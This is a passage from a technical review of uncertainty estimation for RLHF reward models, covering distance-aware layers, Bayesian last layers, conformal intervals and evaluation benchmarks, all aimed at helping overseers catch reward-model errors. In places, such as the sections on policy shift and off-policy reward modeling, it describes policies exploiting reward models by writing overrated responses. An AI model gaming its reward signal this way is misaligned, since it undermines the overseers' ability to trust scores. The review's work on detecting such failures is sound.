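The linear head's uncertainty doesn't measure distance from the training data. In the two-feature example, $(10, 0)$ gets an uncertainty of 1.0 even if the training data include many responses like it, while $(0, 0.1)$ gets 0.05 even if they include nothing similar. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) to fix this, and Xu and colleagues use it. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. In the one used here, nearby inputs have similar outputs and uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

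Their pairwise model produces one embedding $h$ for the two responses together and passes it through a layer of fixed random waves:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh + b), \qquad \phi(h)^\top \phi(h') \approx e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}$$

The developer draws $W$ and $b$ at random once and never trains them. With many waves ($D$ was 4,096), the dot product of two outputs approximates a similarity that depends only on the distance between their embeddings. This similarity is 1 for identical embeddings, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A trained linear layer on top computes the score gap, $g = \phi(h)^\top\beta$.

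Because $g$ is linear in $\beta$, the Laplace recipe applies again with $\phi$ in place of $d$. Xu and colleagues trained for two passes over the data, froze the weights, and used a third pass to compute the covariance:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

Waiting until the end matters because the embeddings move during training, and a covariance computed from old embeddings would not match the finished model. For a new pair, the uncertainty factor and the adjusted gap are

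$$u = \sqrt{1 + 10\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \text{adjusted gap} = g/u$$

The factor $u$ has a minimum of 1, and Xu and colleagues chose the multiplier of 10. With a gap of 1, a factor of 1.4 lowers the preference probability from 0.73 to 0.67. Dividing the gap by $u$ never changes which response ranks higher. The factor is also hard to interpret without a reference distribution. On the RewardBench benchmark, 42.5% of pairs had a factor above 1.30, but only 1.9% had one above 1.45.

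The added layer cost little accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared it with a plain preference model trained on the same 6,766 pairs:

| Test set | Plain preference model | With SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.7% | 87.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.7% | 68.0% |

The first difference is three pairs out of 352. But the RewardBench gap of 0.4 percentage points is the smallest among the three learning rates with results for both models. The plain model led by 0.7 and 1.6 points at the other two, so a small loss of accuracy seems real.

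### Uncertainty in the adapters, and learned last layers

Some methods extend the distribution to weights below the last layer, usually the small LoRA matrices. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied the Laplace approximation to a reward model's LoRA weights in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. The formula stays the same, except that the gradient of the score with respect to those weights replaces $z$. They computed a variance for each response separately, so the prompt constant can inflate it. Subtracting the two responses' gradients before computing the variance would prevent this.

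Newer methods for fine-tuned language models mostly draw random versions of the adapter and average the predictions, as *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both adapter matrices random, while *BaLoRA* (2026) adds noise to one of them in an amount that depends on the input. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) lists a method that converts an already trained adapter without further gradient training. That paper's own experiments draw ten samples per prediction, so scoring takes much of the compute that an ensemble would need.

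Variational last layers learn the mean and spread of the head's weights together during training, rather than fitting the weights first and measuring curvature afterward. Training balances fit to the data against distance from the prior. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) combines such a layer with adapters. In reward modeling, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents epistemic uncertainty with random final weights and ambiguity in people's preferences with a random representation of the response. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) argues that variational last layers capture uncertainty only about the final linear step and estimate uncertainty poorly where data are sparse, which is where an overseer most needs the estimate.

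### What the embedding leaves out

Like the small ensemble heads that share one base, a Bayesian output layer can use only the information in the embedding, so two responses with the same embedding get the same score and the same uncertainty even if their texts differ. Suppose a reward model's embedding captures tone, length and structure but not whether a medicine dose is correct. If two answers differ only in that one gives the correct dose and the other gives ten times as much, the predicted score gap between them is 0, with a spread of 0. A reviewer would see a confident prediction that people have no preference.

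Researchers call this feature collapse, which *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes as a model representing a novel input the same way as a known one. The collapse can be partial. If the embedding records the error as a shift of 0.01 in a direction that no comparison has tested, with $\lambda = 1$ the error adds a spread of only 0.01. Reward training does little to make the network record the dose more strongly if raters never checked it.

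Spectral normalization is meant to prevent collapse by limiting how far each layer can stretch its input. In networks with skip connections, this limit helps keep distinct inputs apart. In one test in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), this kind of constraint separated familiar and unfamiliar inputs that otherwise overlapped in the embedding. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes normalizing every residual block. Xu and colleagues normalized only a linear layer in the last block, so the earlier blocks could still merge different responses. Preserving distance may also be the wrong goal for some errors, since a wrong digit changes very little of the text.

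A Bayesian output layer captures uncertainty only in the last layer's weights, so its usefulness depends on whether a reward model's uncertainty comes mainly from those weights or from the features they use. Zhang and colleagues argue that it comes mainly from the weights, because pretraining on huge amounts of text produces general features, while the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer on better data made networks rely much less on spurious patterns, which implies that the features already contained the needed information.

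Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) offer broader support for using only the last layer in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* They compared last-layer uncertainty with uncertainty over all the weights, using a linear approximation around the trained network. The two performed comparably on regression, classification and language tasks. In their theory, the full version had an advantage only when training examples far outnumber the network's width, as they often do in reward modeling, and in experiments even that advantage disappeared once the network was trained. But both versions start from the same trained network, so the comparison is weak evidence about information the network has already discarded.

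Ono and colleagues prove that a ranking looks at least as stable when only the head's weights can change slightly as when all the weights can. In their experiments, rankings that were more stable under changes to the head were also more stable under changes to the whole network, so the head can still be useful for sorting cases by stability. *RewardUQ* found that methods using a fixed embedding worked much better when it came from a model already tuned for reward modeling than when it came from a general language model. This suggests that embeddings do not always contain the necessary information in a usable form.

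A developer can test whether the embedding captures a particular defect, such as a wrong dose, by inserting it into familiar responses and measuring how much the embedding and the uncertainty change. If both barely change, low uncertainty on a new response is not evidence that the response lacks that defect.

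## Building intervals with a set error rate by conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the developer chooses an error rate, measures the model's errors on labeled cases held back from training, and makes the intervals just wide enough to achieve that rate. Ensembles and Bayesian layers also produce a spread, but a reviewer can't tell from a spread of 0.6 how often the score will be off by more than 0.6.

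### The recipe and its proof

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of labeled cases not used in training. Suppose a model predicts the rating from 1 to 10 that a judge would give a response. The developer has 99 rated responses and wants intervals that miss the judge's rating 10% of the time.

1. Compute the model's error on each of the 99 responses, ignoring its sign.
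2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest, say 1.5.
4. For each new response, report the predicted rating plus or minus 1.5.

With $n$ calibration cases and a miss rate of $\alpha$, the position to take is $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

To see why this works, suppose the judge also rates the new response, so that there are 100 errors to rank. If the new response comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The interval contains the judge's rating if the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. Without ties, this happens exactly when the new error is among the 90 smallest of the 100, so the probability is 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

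Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, holds even for a very poor model and a small sample. A poor model gets wide intervals. If its scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, the intervals will be wide enough to absorb it. With only eight ratings, $k$ is 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval has to be unbounded.

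The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. For one set of 99 ratings, actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, or about 1 point with 999 ratings.

This simple version gives every response the same half-width, so it can't show which scores are doubtful. A developer can fix that by dividing each error by the ensemble's spread on that response before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.5, a response with a spread of 0.2 gets an interval of ±0.5, and one with a spread of 0.8 gets ±2.0. Coverage is still 90%, but if the spread tracks error as weakly as Gleave and Irving found, many of the wide intervals will go to responses whose scores have small errors.

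An interval can meet its coverage target and still be too wide to be informative. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the width of conformal intervals to measure a model judge's uncertainty. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested sets of plausible ratings for summaries scored from 1 to 5. With a 90% target, the sets for one judge's coherence ratings reached 94.7% coverage but contained an average of 3.04 of the five possible ratings. Lowering the target to 80% reduced the average only to 2.98, probably because whole-number ratings leave few set sizes to choose from.

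### Sets for comparisons

For a comparison, the error is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the response the judge chose. Suppose the 90th smallest of 99 such errors is 0.70. The set for a new pair then includes every response with a preference probability of at least 0.30:

| Preference probability for A | Preference probability for B | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.15 | {A} |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | {A, B} |
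| 0.20 | 0.80 | {B} |

The set {A, B} means that the model cannot predict which response the judge would choose at this error rate. One response may still be better than the other. A very accurate model can also produce empty sets. For example, if the threshold is 0.40, a response needs a probability of at least 0.60 to be included, so a pair with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 produces an empty set. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets an empty set as a sign that a case is too unusual to classify, but here it only means that the two probabilities are unusually close, so an overseer should treat it like {A, B}.

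Because {A, B} always contains the judge's choice, every miss comes from one of the other sets. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters. They calibrated a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on 500 human comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset and tested it on 1,200 more. With a 90% target, the sets contained the human's choice 89.0% of the time and averaged 1.66 members.

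The model ranked about 40% of pairs wrongly, which puts the threshold above 0.5 and rules out empty sets. Every set therefore contained one response or both, and about 34% contained only one. All the misses, 11% of all pairs, were in these single-response sets, so those sets were wrong about a third of the time. A reviewer who took {A} to mean 90% confidence in A would be badly misled.

### The label is what the set covers

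The guarantee applies to the label a judge would give, which may not reflect the response's true quality. If judges overrate long answers by one point, the calibration ratings for those answers will be one point too high, and the intervals will cover the inflated ratings at the guaranteed rate.

Disagreement among judges also widens the intervals. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a perfect model has to return {A, B} for most pairs to reach 90% coverage. So a training lead can't tell from {A, B} whether more labels would help.

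When judges disagree, a case has no single true label to cover. Daheim and Gurevych (2026) face this problem with peer-review scores and tutoring strategies in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*. When an item has several labels, they calibrate on all of them, so the guarantee applies to the distribution of people's answers. The theoretical guarantee weakens from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$, or from 90% to 80% in the example, although they note that actual coverage often stays near the original target.

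### Average coverage and coverage case by case

Coverage of 90% overall can hide coverage of 50% on a tenth of cases. If a tenth of the prompts are medical questions and the intervals cover half of those, coverage of 94.4% on the rest still gives

$$0.9 \times 0.944 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage. Conditional coverage means 90% for every kind of case or, in its strictest form, for every individual input, which is what a reviewer looking at one response would want. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can guarantee exact conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the result for continuous features, where any method that gives the strict guarantee must produce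 trivial sets. This is because no calibration case has exactly the same features as the new response, so without assumptions the new response's rating could be anything.

A developer can get coverage within each group by calibrating each one separately. With 99 rated medical responses, for example, the rank argument applies to medical responses alone. If a tenth of prompts are medical and the developer samples at random, collecting those 99 responses takes about 990 labels. The method also works only for groups that the developer defines in advance and can recognize in new cases.

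### Exchangeability and a changing policy

The rank argument requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. If the model has trained on the calibration cases, they are not exchangeable with new ones, because its errors on cases it has trained on tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases.

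Training a policy breaks the assumption too. Suppose the 99 rated responses came from the policy before training. Training moves the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, so errors on new responses tend to rank near the top when compared with the original 99 errors. If 30% of the new responses have errors above 1.5, coverage is 70%, but the overseer still sees an interval of ±1.5.

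*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), which deals with planning around other moving agents, notes that every policy update breaks exchangeability. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes feedback covariate shift, a further complication in which past data shape the policy and the policy produces the next data. The cases therefore depend on one another as well as changing over time. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) show in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* that exchangeability can fail even without training, when a model's sampling temperature or numerical precision changes.

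Coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this form. With a 90% target, a distance of 0.05 leaves at least 85% coverage, and there is no guarantee once the distance reaches 0.9.

### Recalibrating as the policy changes

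**Reweighting.** A developer can reuse old ratings by giving more weight to responses that the new policy is more likely to write. The weight is a ratio of probabilities, which language models let the developer compute exactly:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

This assumes that the prompts and the judges' standards stay the same, and that the old policy could have written anything the new one writes. Long responses make the weights extreme. If the new policy makes each token of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. If one of the 99 calibration cases has that weight and the rest have a weight of 1, they give about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted cases. The new response also has a weight, and its error is unknown. If its weight is also 145, it makes up 37% of the total weight, more than the 10%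 allowed for misses, so the interval is unbounded.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Policy Control* that using weighted intervals to choose a policy voids their coverage guarantee, which holds for a policy fixed in advance. The choice favors policies whose risk happens to look lower in the data than it is. A training lead makes this mistake by comparing intervals from several checkpoints and keeping the checkpoint whose interval looks best. The paper's method uses calibration data from a safe policy to set a limit on the probability ratio. The researchers tested it on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on reward models.

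**Adaptive calibration.** Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that adjusts the intervals after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(0.10 - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The changes balance when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the policy keeps changing. The method works without exchangeability, but it requires a judge's label after each prediction, and coverage can be poor for a while after a sudden change.

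*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* widens the intervals by adding a margin to the threshold in proportion to the change in the policy. This requires a known limit on how much a given change can increase the error. For a reward model, the developer doesn't know that limit.

The most direct solution is to recalibrate on newly labeled responses from the current policy. Fayyazi and colleagues do this at regular intervals during training to decide how many answers to sample for each problem. Their tasks have known answers or automatic tests, so recalibration takes only computing time. For open-ended responses, it requires human ratings. Twenty rounds of 99 ratings would take 1,980 in total, and each calibration is strictly valid only for the policy that wrote the responses. Between rounds, the developer has to assume that the policy changes little.

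### Intervals built from predicted quantiles

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train the reward model to predict how widely ratings could vary for each response. It outputs a series of quantiles, such as the values below which 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings should fall, and the median serves as the reward. The training loss for each quantile penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 when the prediction is one point too low and 0.1 when it is one point too high, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction.

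The quantiles divide the rating scale into $K$ bins that should each contain the same share of ratings, so bins are narrow where ratings are concentrated. For each calibration response, Pan and colleagues find the narrowest bin, then the narrowest pair of adjacent bins, and so on, and record how many bins it takes to include the actual rating. They sort these counts and pick one by the same rule as before. For a new response, the interval is the narrowest run of that many adjacent bins.

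Suppose there are ten bins and the chosen count is nine, so the interval leaves out the wider of the two end bins. If one response's bins run from 2.0 to 4.4, and the lowest bin is 0.6 wide and the highest 0.8, the interval is 2.0 to 3.6. If another response's bins run from 1.0 to 5.0, and the lowest bin is 0.5 wide and the highest 0.4, the interval is 1.5 to 5.0. The second interval is more than twice as wide, and Pan and colleagues use such differences to give doubtful scores less influence in policy training. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses a related method for models that score the steps of a solution, but computes only a lower limit, which suits an overseer worried mainly about scores that are too high.

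Pan and colleagues claim conditional coverage, and they need three assumptions to get around the impossibility result: the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the predicted quantiles approach the true ones, and the ratings for each response have a single peak. Even then, their result holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, and for all but a vanishing share of responses. *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms* (2021) made similar assumptions about quantiles and peaks for an earlier method.

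The result depends mostly on the assumption about quantiles. If the model already predicted the true distribution of ratings for nearly every response, its intervals would have nearly the right coverage without calibration. The assumption also conflicts with ratings on a five-point scale. If 70% of judges would give a response a 4, no value has exactly half of the ratings at or below it, however much training data the model has. The assumption allows a small share of responses to be exceptions, but that share is measured under the training distribution, and a policy trained against the reward model may come to write mostly exceptions.

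The single peak matters even for marginal coverage, although Pan and colleagues list only exchangeability as a condition of that theorem. Their proof assumes that each longer run of bins contains the shorter ones. Suppose four bins have widths of 1.0, 3.0, 1.2 and 1.2. The shortest single bin is the first, but the shortest pair is the third and fourth. The one-bin interval therefore covers a rating in the first bin, but the two-bin interval misses it. This can happen when raters split into two groups, so the guarantee is least secure where raters disagree most. Requiring each run to extend the previous one would fix the problem.

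The method also needs a rating for each response, for both training and calibration, but most reward models learn from comparisons. Pan and colleagues used three datasets with ratings and took the calibration cases from the training data. They acknowledge that severe changes during policy training could make the intervals unreliable, and they leave recalibration during training to future work. Their main results measure prediction accuracy on the cases the model is most confident about, not coverage.

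### Bounding rewards that nobody observes

LatentCP-DPO instead uses comparisons to try to bound the underlying reward gap. It adapts LatentCP, which Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) introduced in *Beyond Prediction* to infer hidden quantities from visible results, such as fire risk from the number of fires. LatentCP requires a known rule for the probability of each result given each possible value of the hidden quantity. Liu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model as this rule for comparisons.

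The developer chooses an error rate $\gamma$ for the judge's choice and a larger one, $\alpha$, for the gap. Ordinary conformal prediction gives a set that misses the judge's choice at rate $\gamma$. The method then keeps every gap $g$ for which Bradley-Terry gives the judge's choice a probability of at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$ of being in that set. If the set is {A}, this means

$$\sigma(g) \ge 1 - \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g \ge \ln\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

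If the set is {A, B}, every gap remains possible.

The proof is short. Let $R$ be the probability, given the true gap, that the judge's choice falls outside the set. Its average is at most $\gamma$, by the conformal guarantee. The method wrongly excludes the true gap only when $R$ exceeds $\gamma/\alpha$. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average,

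$$P\big(R > \gamma/\alpha\big) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{\gamma/\alpha} \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.30$, the bounds for a set of {A} are:

| $\gamma$ | Lowest preference probability for A | Lowest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 3.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The bound depends on the developer's settings and is the same for every pair with the set {A}, so an overseer cannot use it to tell those pairs apart. A smaller $\gamma$ gives a stronger bound but produces fewer single-response sets. Liu and colleagues saw this tradeoff when they extended the method to rankings of six responses. The sets settled the order of at least one pair of responses for only 0.15% of prompts at $\gamma = 0.01$, compared with 28% at $\gamma = 0.28$.

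The guarantee is again an average, and the set {A, B} always satisfies it because it excludes neither response. In the HelpSteer2 test, where $\gamma = 0.10$ would give the same sets, 34% of pairs had a set with only one response. With $\alpha = 0.30$, the theorem would allow the bound to be wrong on nine in ten of those pairs.

Liu and colleagues use the bounds in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version trains against the least favorable gap the bounds allow. With $\gamma = 0.04$ and a set of {A}, it pushes the preference probability toward 0.87, whereas ordinary DPO pushes it toward 1. With {A, B}, it pushes the probability toward 0.5. On HelpSteer2, its policy ranked 59.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 58.4% for ordinary DPO. The benefit was clearer after they reversed 20% of the training labels. Between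 the fourth and eighth passes over the data, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while their method's stayed near 57.4%.

The theorem needs exchangeable pairs, so it has the same trouble with a changing policy as other conformal methods, and Liu and colleagues leave training on new responses to future work. It also needs Bradley-Terry to be right. For a single pair, one can make that true by definition, since every preference probability corresponds to some gap. But the gap is then only the preference probability on another scale. If the gap is supposed to measure quality, any bias in the judges makes the model wrong. Liu and colleagues show that the failure rate is then at most

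$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right)$$

where, for comparisons, $\Delta$ is the average difference between the judges' actual preference probability and the one Bradley-Terry gives for the true gap. With $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, an average difference of 4 percentage points raises the permitted failure rate from 30% to 60%, and a difference of 10 points leaves no guarantee.

The true gaps in human data are unknown, so Liu and colleagues tested this part by assigning artificial rewards to real sets of six responses and simulating the rankings. With $\alpha = 0.30$, the method had to include the assigned rewards at least 70% of the time, and it did so 97.5% of the time. Coverage stayed near 98% when they swapped two neighboring responses in 10% of the rankings, or made the later choices in each ranking up to 10% noisier. But these changes add random noise, and a consistent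 bias toward longer answers could lower coverage more.

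## Checking the estimates and choosing among the three methods

An uncertainty estimate is a prediction of when the reward model will be wrong, so a developer can test it. The test requires labeled comparisons held out from both training and calibration. Conformal intervals need testing too, because they can reach their target coverage while being wide where the reward model is accurate and narrow where it is wrong.

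### Four measurements

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the stated preference probabilities are from what people choose. The developer groups the comparisons into bins by stated probability. In bin $m$, which holds $n_m$ of the $n$ comparisons, let $p_m$ be the average stated probability and $o_m$ the share of comparisons in which people made the predicted choice:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert o_m - p_m\rvert$$

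If a bin holds a fifth of the comparisons, and its average stated probability is 0.90 but people agree 82% of the time, the bin adds 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.82) = 0.016 to the total. *RewardUQ* enters every comparison twice, once in each order, because the choice of which response counts as A is arbitrary.

Some estimators also give a lower and an upper bound on the preference probability. *RewardUQ* introduces the expected bound calibration error (EBCE) for these bounds, which counts an error only when the observed preference rate falls outside them. If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.70 and people preferred the response 64% of the time, the bin's error is 0.06. If they preferred it 75% of the time, the error is zero. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would give an EBCE of zero, so a low EBCE means little unless the bounds are narrow enough to show which response people prefer in some comparisons.

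The remaining two measurements are the rate of confident errors and the accuracy on the cases marked safe. Both need a rule for what counts as confident. In *RewardUQ*, a judgment is confident when the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Suppose a reward model ranks 850 of 1,000 comparisons correctly, and its uncertainty estimate marks 600 of the correct judgments and 30 of the wrong ones as confident:

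| | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 600 | 30 | 630 | 95.2% |
| Not confident | 250 | 120 | 370 | 67.6% |
| All | 850 | 150 | 1,000 | 85.0% |

A reviewer who checks the 370 unconfident judgments and corrects every mistake will fix 120 of the 150 errors. Checking 370 judgments at random would fix about 56. The reviewer misses the 30 confident errors under either reading of the estimate, because nothing marks them for review. *RewardUQ* reports these errors as a share of all comparisons, here 3.0%. A reviewer deciding whether to trust a confident judgment needs the share of confident judgments that are wrong, which is 4.8%.

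ECE can be zero even when a model's probabilities don't separate the pairs it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. A model that gives its favored response a probability of 0.85 on every pair has an ECE of zero on these comparisons. So does a model that gives 0.952 on the 630 confident pairs and 0.676 on the rest, but only the second model helps the reviewer identify which pairs to check. The ensemble that Gleave and Irving tested had a milder form of the first model's weakness, because its average predictions were well calibrated but the disagreement among its members was barely related to error.

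The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It does distinguish the two models, at 0.128 for the constant model and 0.110 for the other. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but for this reason relies on the Brier score and a similar measure for its comparisons.

A poor ECE is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjust their model's probabilities by fitting two numbers to labeled cases, and about a hundred labels are enough. But the adjustment keeps the cases in the same order, so the 630 most confident judgments still include the same 30 errors. A developer whose estimate ranks cases badly therefore needs a better estimate.

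Small tests give imprecise estimates of how often confident cases are wrong. With 30 errors in 630 confident cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 7%. With 3 errors in 63 cases, it runs from about 1% to 13%. The developer can also make confident errors rarer by widening the interval for every case, which leaves fewer confident cases. A fair comparison of two estimates therefore uses the same number of confident cases for each.

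### RewardUQ's comparison of four estimators

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, tests four estimators with the same procedure. One measures disagreement among small heads on a frozen network, another among LoRA adapters, and a third among dropout masks. The fourth is a Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from Qwen 3, a general language model, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already trained on about 26 million comparisons.

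They trained on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference data (273,000). They used about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback comparisons to choose settings such as the learning rate. They kept only settings with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01, then took the ones with the highest ranking score. They ran the final tests on RewardBench.

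The ranking score rewards confident correct judgments and penalizes confident errors. If $a$ is the accuracy, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the shares of all comparisons that are confident and true or confident and false, then

$$RS = \frac{CT}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{CF}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

For the 1,000 comparisons above, this is 0.60/0.88 − 0.03/0.32, or 0.59. If the same model marked every judgment as confident, it would score 0.50.

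The formula reflects a choice about how heavily to penalize confident errors. At 85% accuracy, one confident error cancels 2.75 confident correct judgments. An estimate that marked 500 correct judgments and no wrong ones as confident would score 0.57, slightly worse than the 0.59 in the example. A reviewer would check 500 cases instead of 370, but no errors would go unchecked. For medical advice, a training lead might well prefer that estimate. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that its score involves tradeoffs that may not suit every use.

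The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. Both methods that rely on a frozen network did much better with Skywork-Reward-V2, and with plain Qwen 3 they fell behind the adapters and dropout, which also train the network underneath. These results don't isolate the value of a suitable embedding, because the Skywork models were also trained on 26 million more comparisons, but that may not matter to a developer choosing which model to download.

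Larger models brought diminishing gains. Their accuracy generally rose or leveled off, but confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct judgments rose. Calibration differed little among the four methods, so ECE alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one. ECE was mostly below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, although EBCE rose sharply when the researchers put small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

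The threshold for a "confident" judgment also differed between estimators. The intervals extended two standard deviations either side of the score for small heads and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. With the same reported spread, a judgment from the small heads therefore required a score gap four times as large as one from the Bayesian head to count as confident. The ranking depends on both the estimator and its chosen interval width, so a different width could change the order.

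*RewardUQ* tested no conformal methods and trained no policies.

### Pan and colleagues' comparison with conformal methods

Pan and colleagues (June 2026) compare conformal methods with ensembles and dropout. Their models predict ratings of single responses: helpfulness in the HelpSteer dataset, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. Each method ranks the test responses by uncertainty, and the researchers measure prediction error on the most confident half. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, along with squared and absolute error. A selection of their results:

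| Method | $R^2$, HelpSteer | $R^2$, UltraFeedback | $R^2$, PKU-SafeRLHF | Squared error, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 1.481 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 | 0.949 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 | 0.473 |
| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 | 1.345 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 | 0.406 |
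| Normalizing flow (MCNF) | 0.527 | 0.769 | 0.955 | 0.503 |
| CLEAR (conformal) | 0.521 | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.432 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 | 0.383 |

Pan and colleagues' own method, which calibrates predicted quantiles, scores best on every measure and dataset. Some margins are small, such as 0.543 against 0.527 on HelpSteer, and the table has no error bars. Conformal methods don't consistently beat the others. The ensemble outperforms plain split conformal prediction on all three datasets, and the normalizing flow, which is not conformal, is among the strongest competing methods. The paper lists a variational last layer among the methods considered, but the table gives no result for it and doesn't show how Bayesian output layers compare.

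Error on the most confident half depends on both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the uncertainty estimate. Suppose one model has an average squared error of 0.4 on all responses and ranks them by uncertainty at random. Another has an average squared error of 0.8, with 0.4 on the half it ranks as most confident and 1.2 on the other half. Both models score 0.4 on the confident half, although only the second model's uncertainty is informative. Reporting the error on the other half as well would distinguish them.

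Split conformal prediction may be an example. Its simplest form gives every response an interval of the same width, so it can't rank responses by uncertainty. If Pan and colleagues used that form, its advantage over the random half must come from better predictions or from chance.

The confident half can also contain responses that are easier to rate. $R^2$ is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the ratings, so the variance can be calculated from the table. On UltraFeedback it was about 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the half that the ensemble marked as confident. The ensemble cut the squared error by 68%, but largely by picking responses whose ratings were close together, and $R^2$ rose only from 0.563 to 0.632. A reviewer may still want to know which responses are easy to rate, but $R^2$ is more useful to a training lead who wants to know whether the model can tell good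 responses from bad ones.

### Testing on the responses a policy learns to write

These comparisons all use fixed sets of responses, but an overseer of a training run has to judge responses from a policy trained against the reward model. Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments don't include policy training.

Good results on earlier responses may not carry over to the policy's later ones, even with unlimited data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why: a reward model unable to represent human preferences exactly only fits them as closely as it can on its training responses. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If it is trained on answers shorter than 300 words, it learns that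 longer is better, however many labels it gets. The policy then learns to write 600-word answers, which the reward model scores far too high.

Selection makes errors larger even when the responses come from the same source. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the score of the best-looking of $K$ responses overstates its quality. If the errors average zero, have variance $v$ and produce extreme values no more often than a normal distribution, the average overstatement is at most

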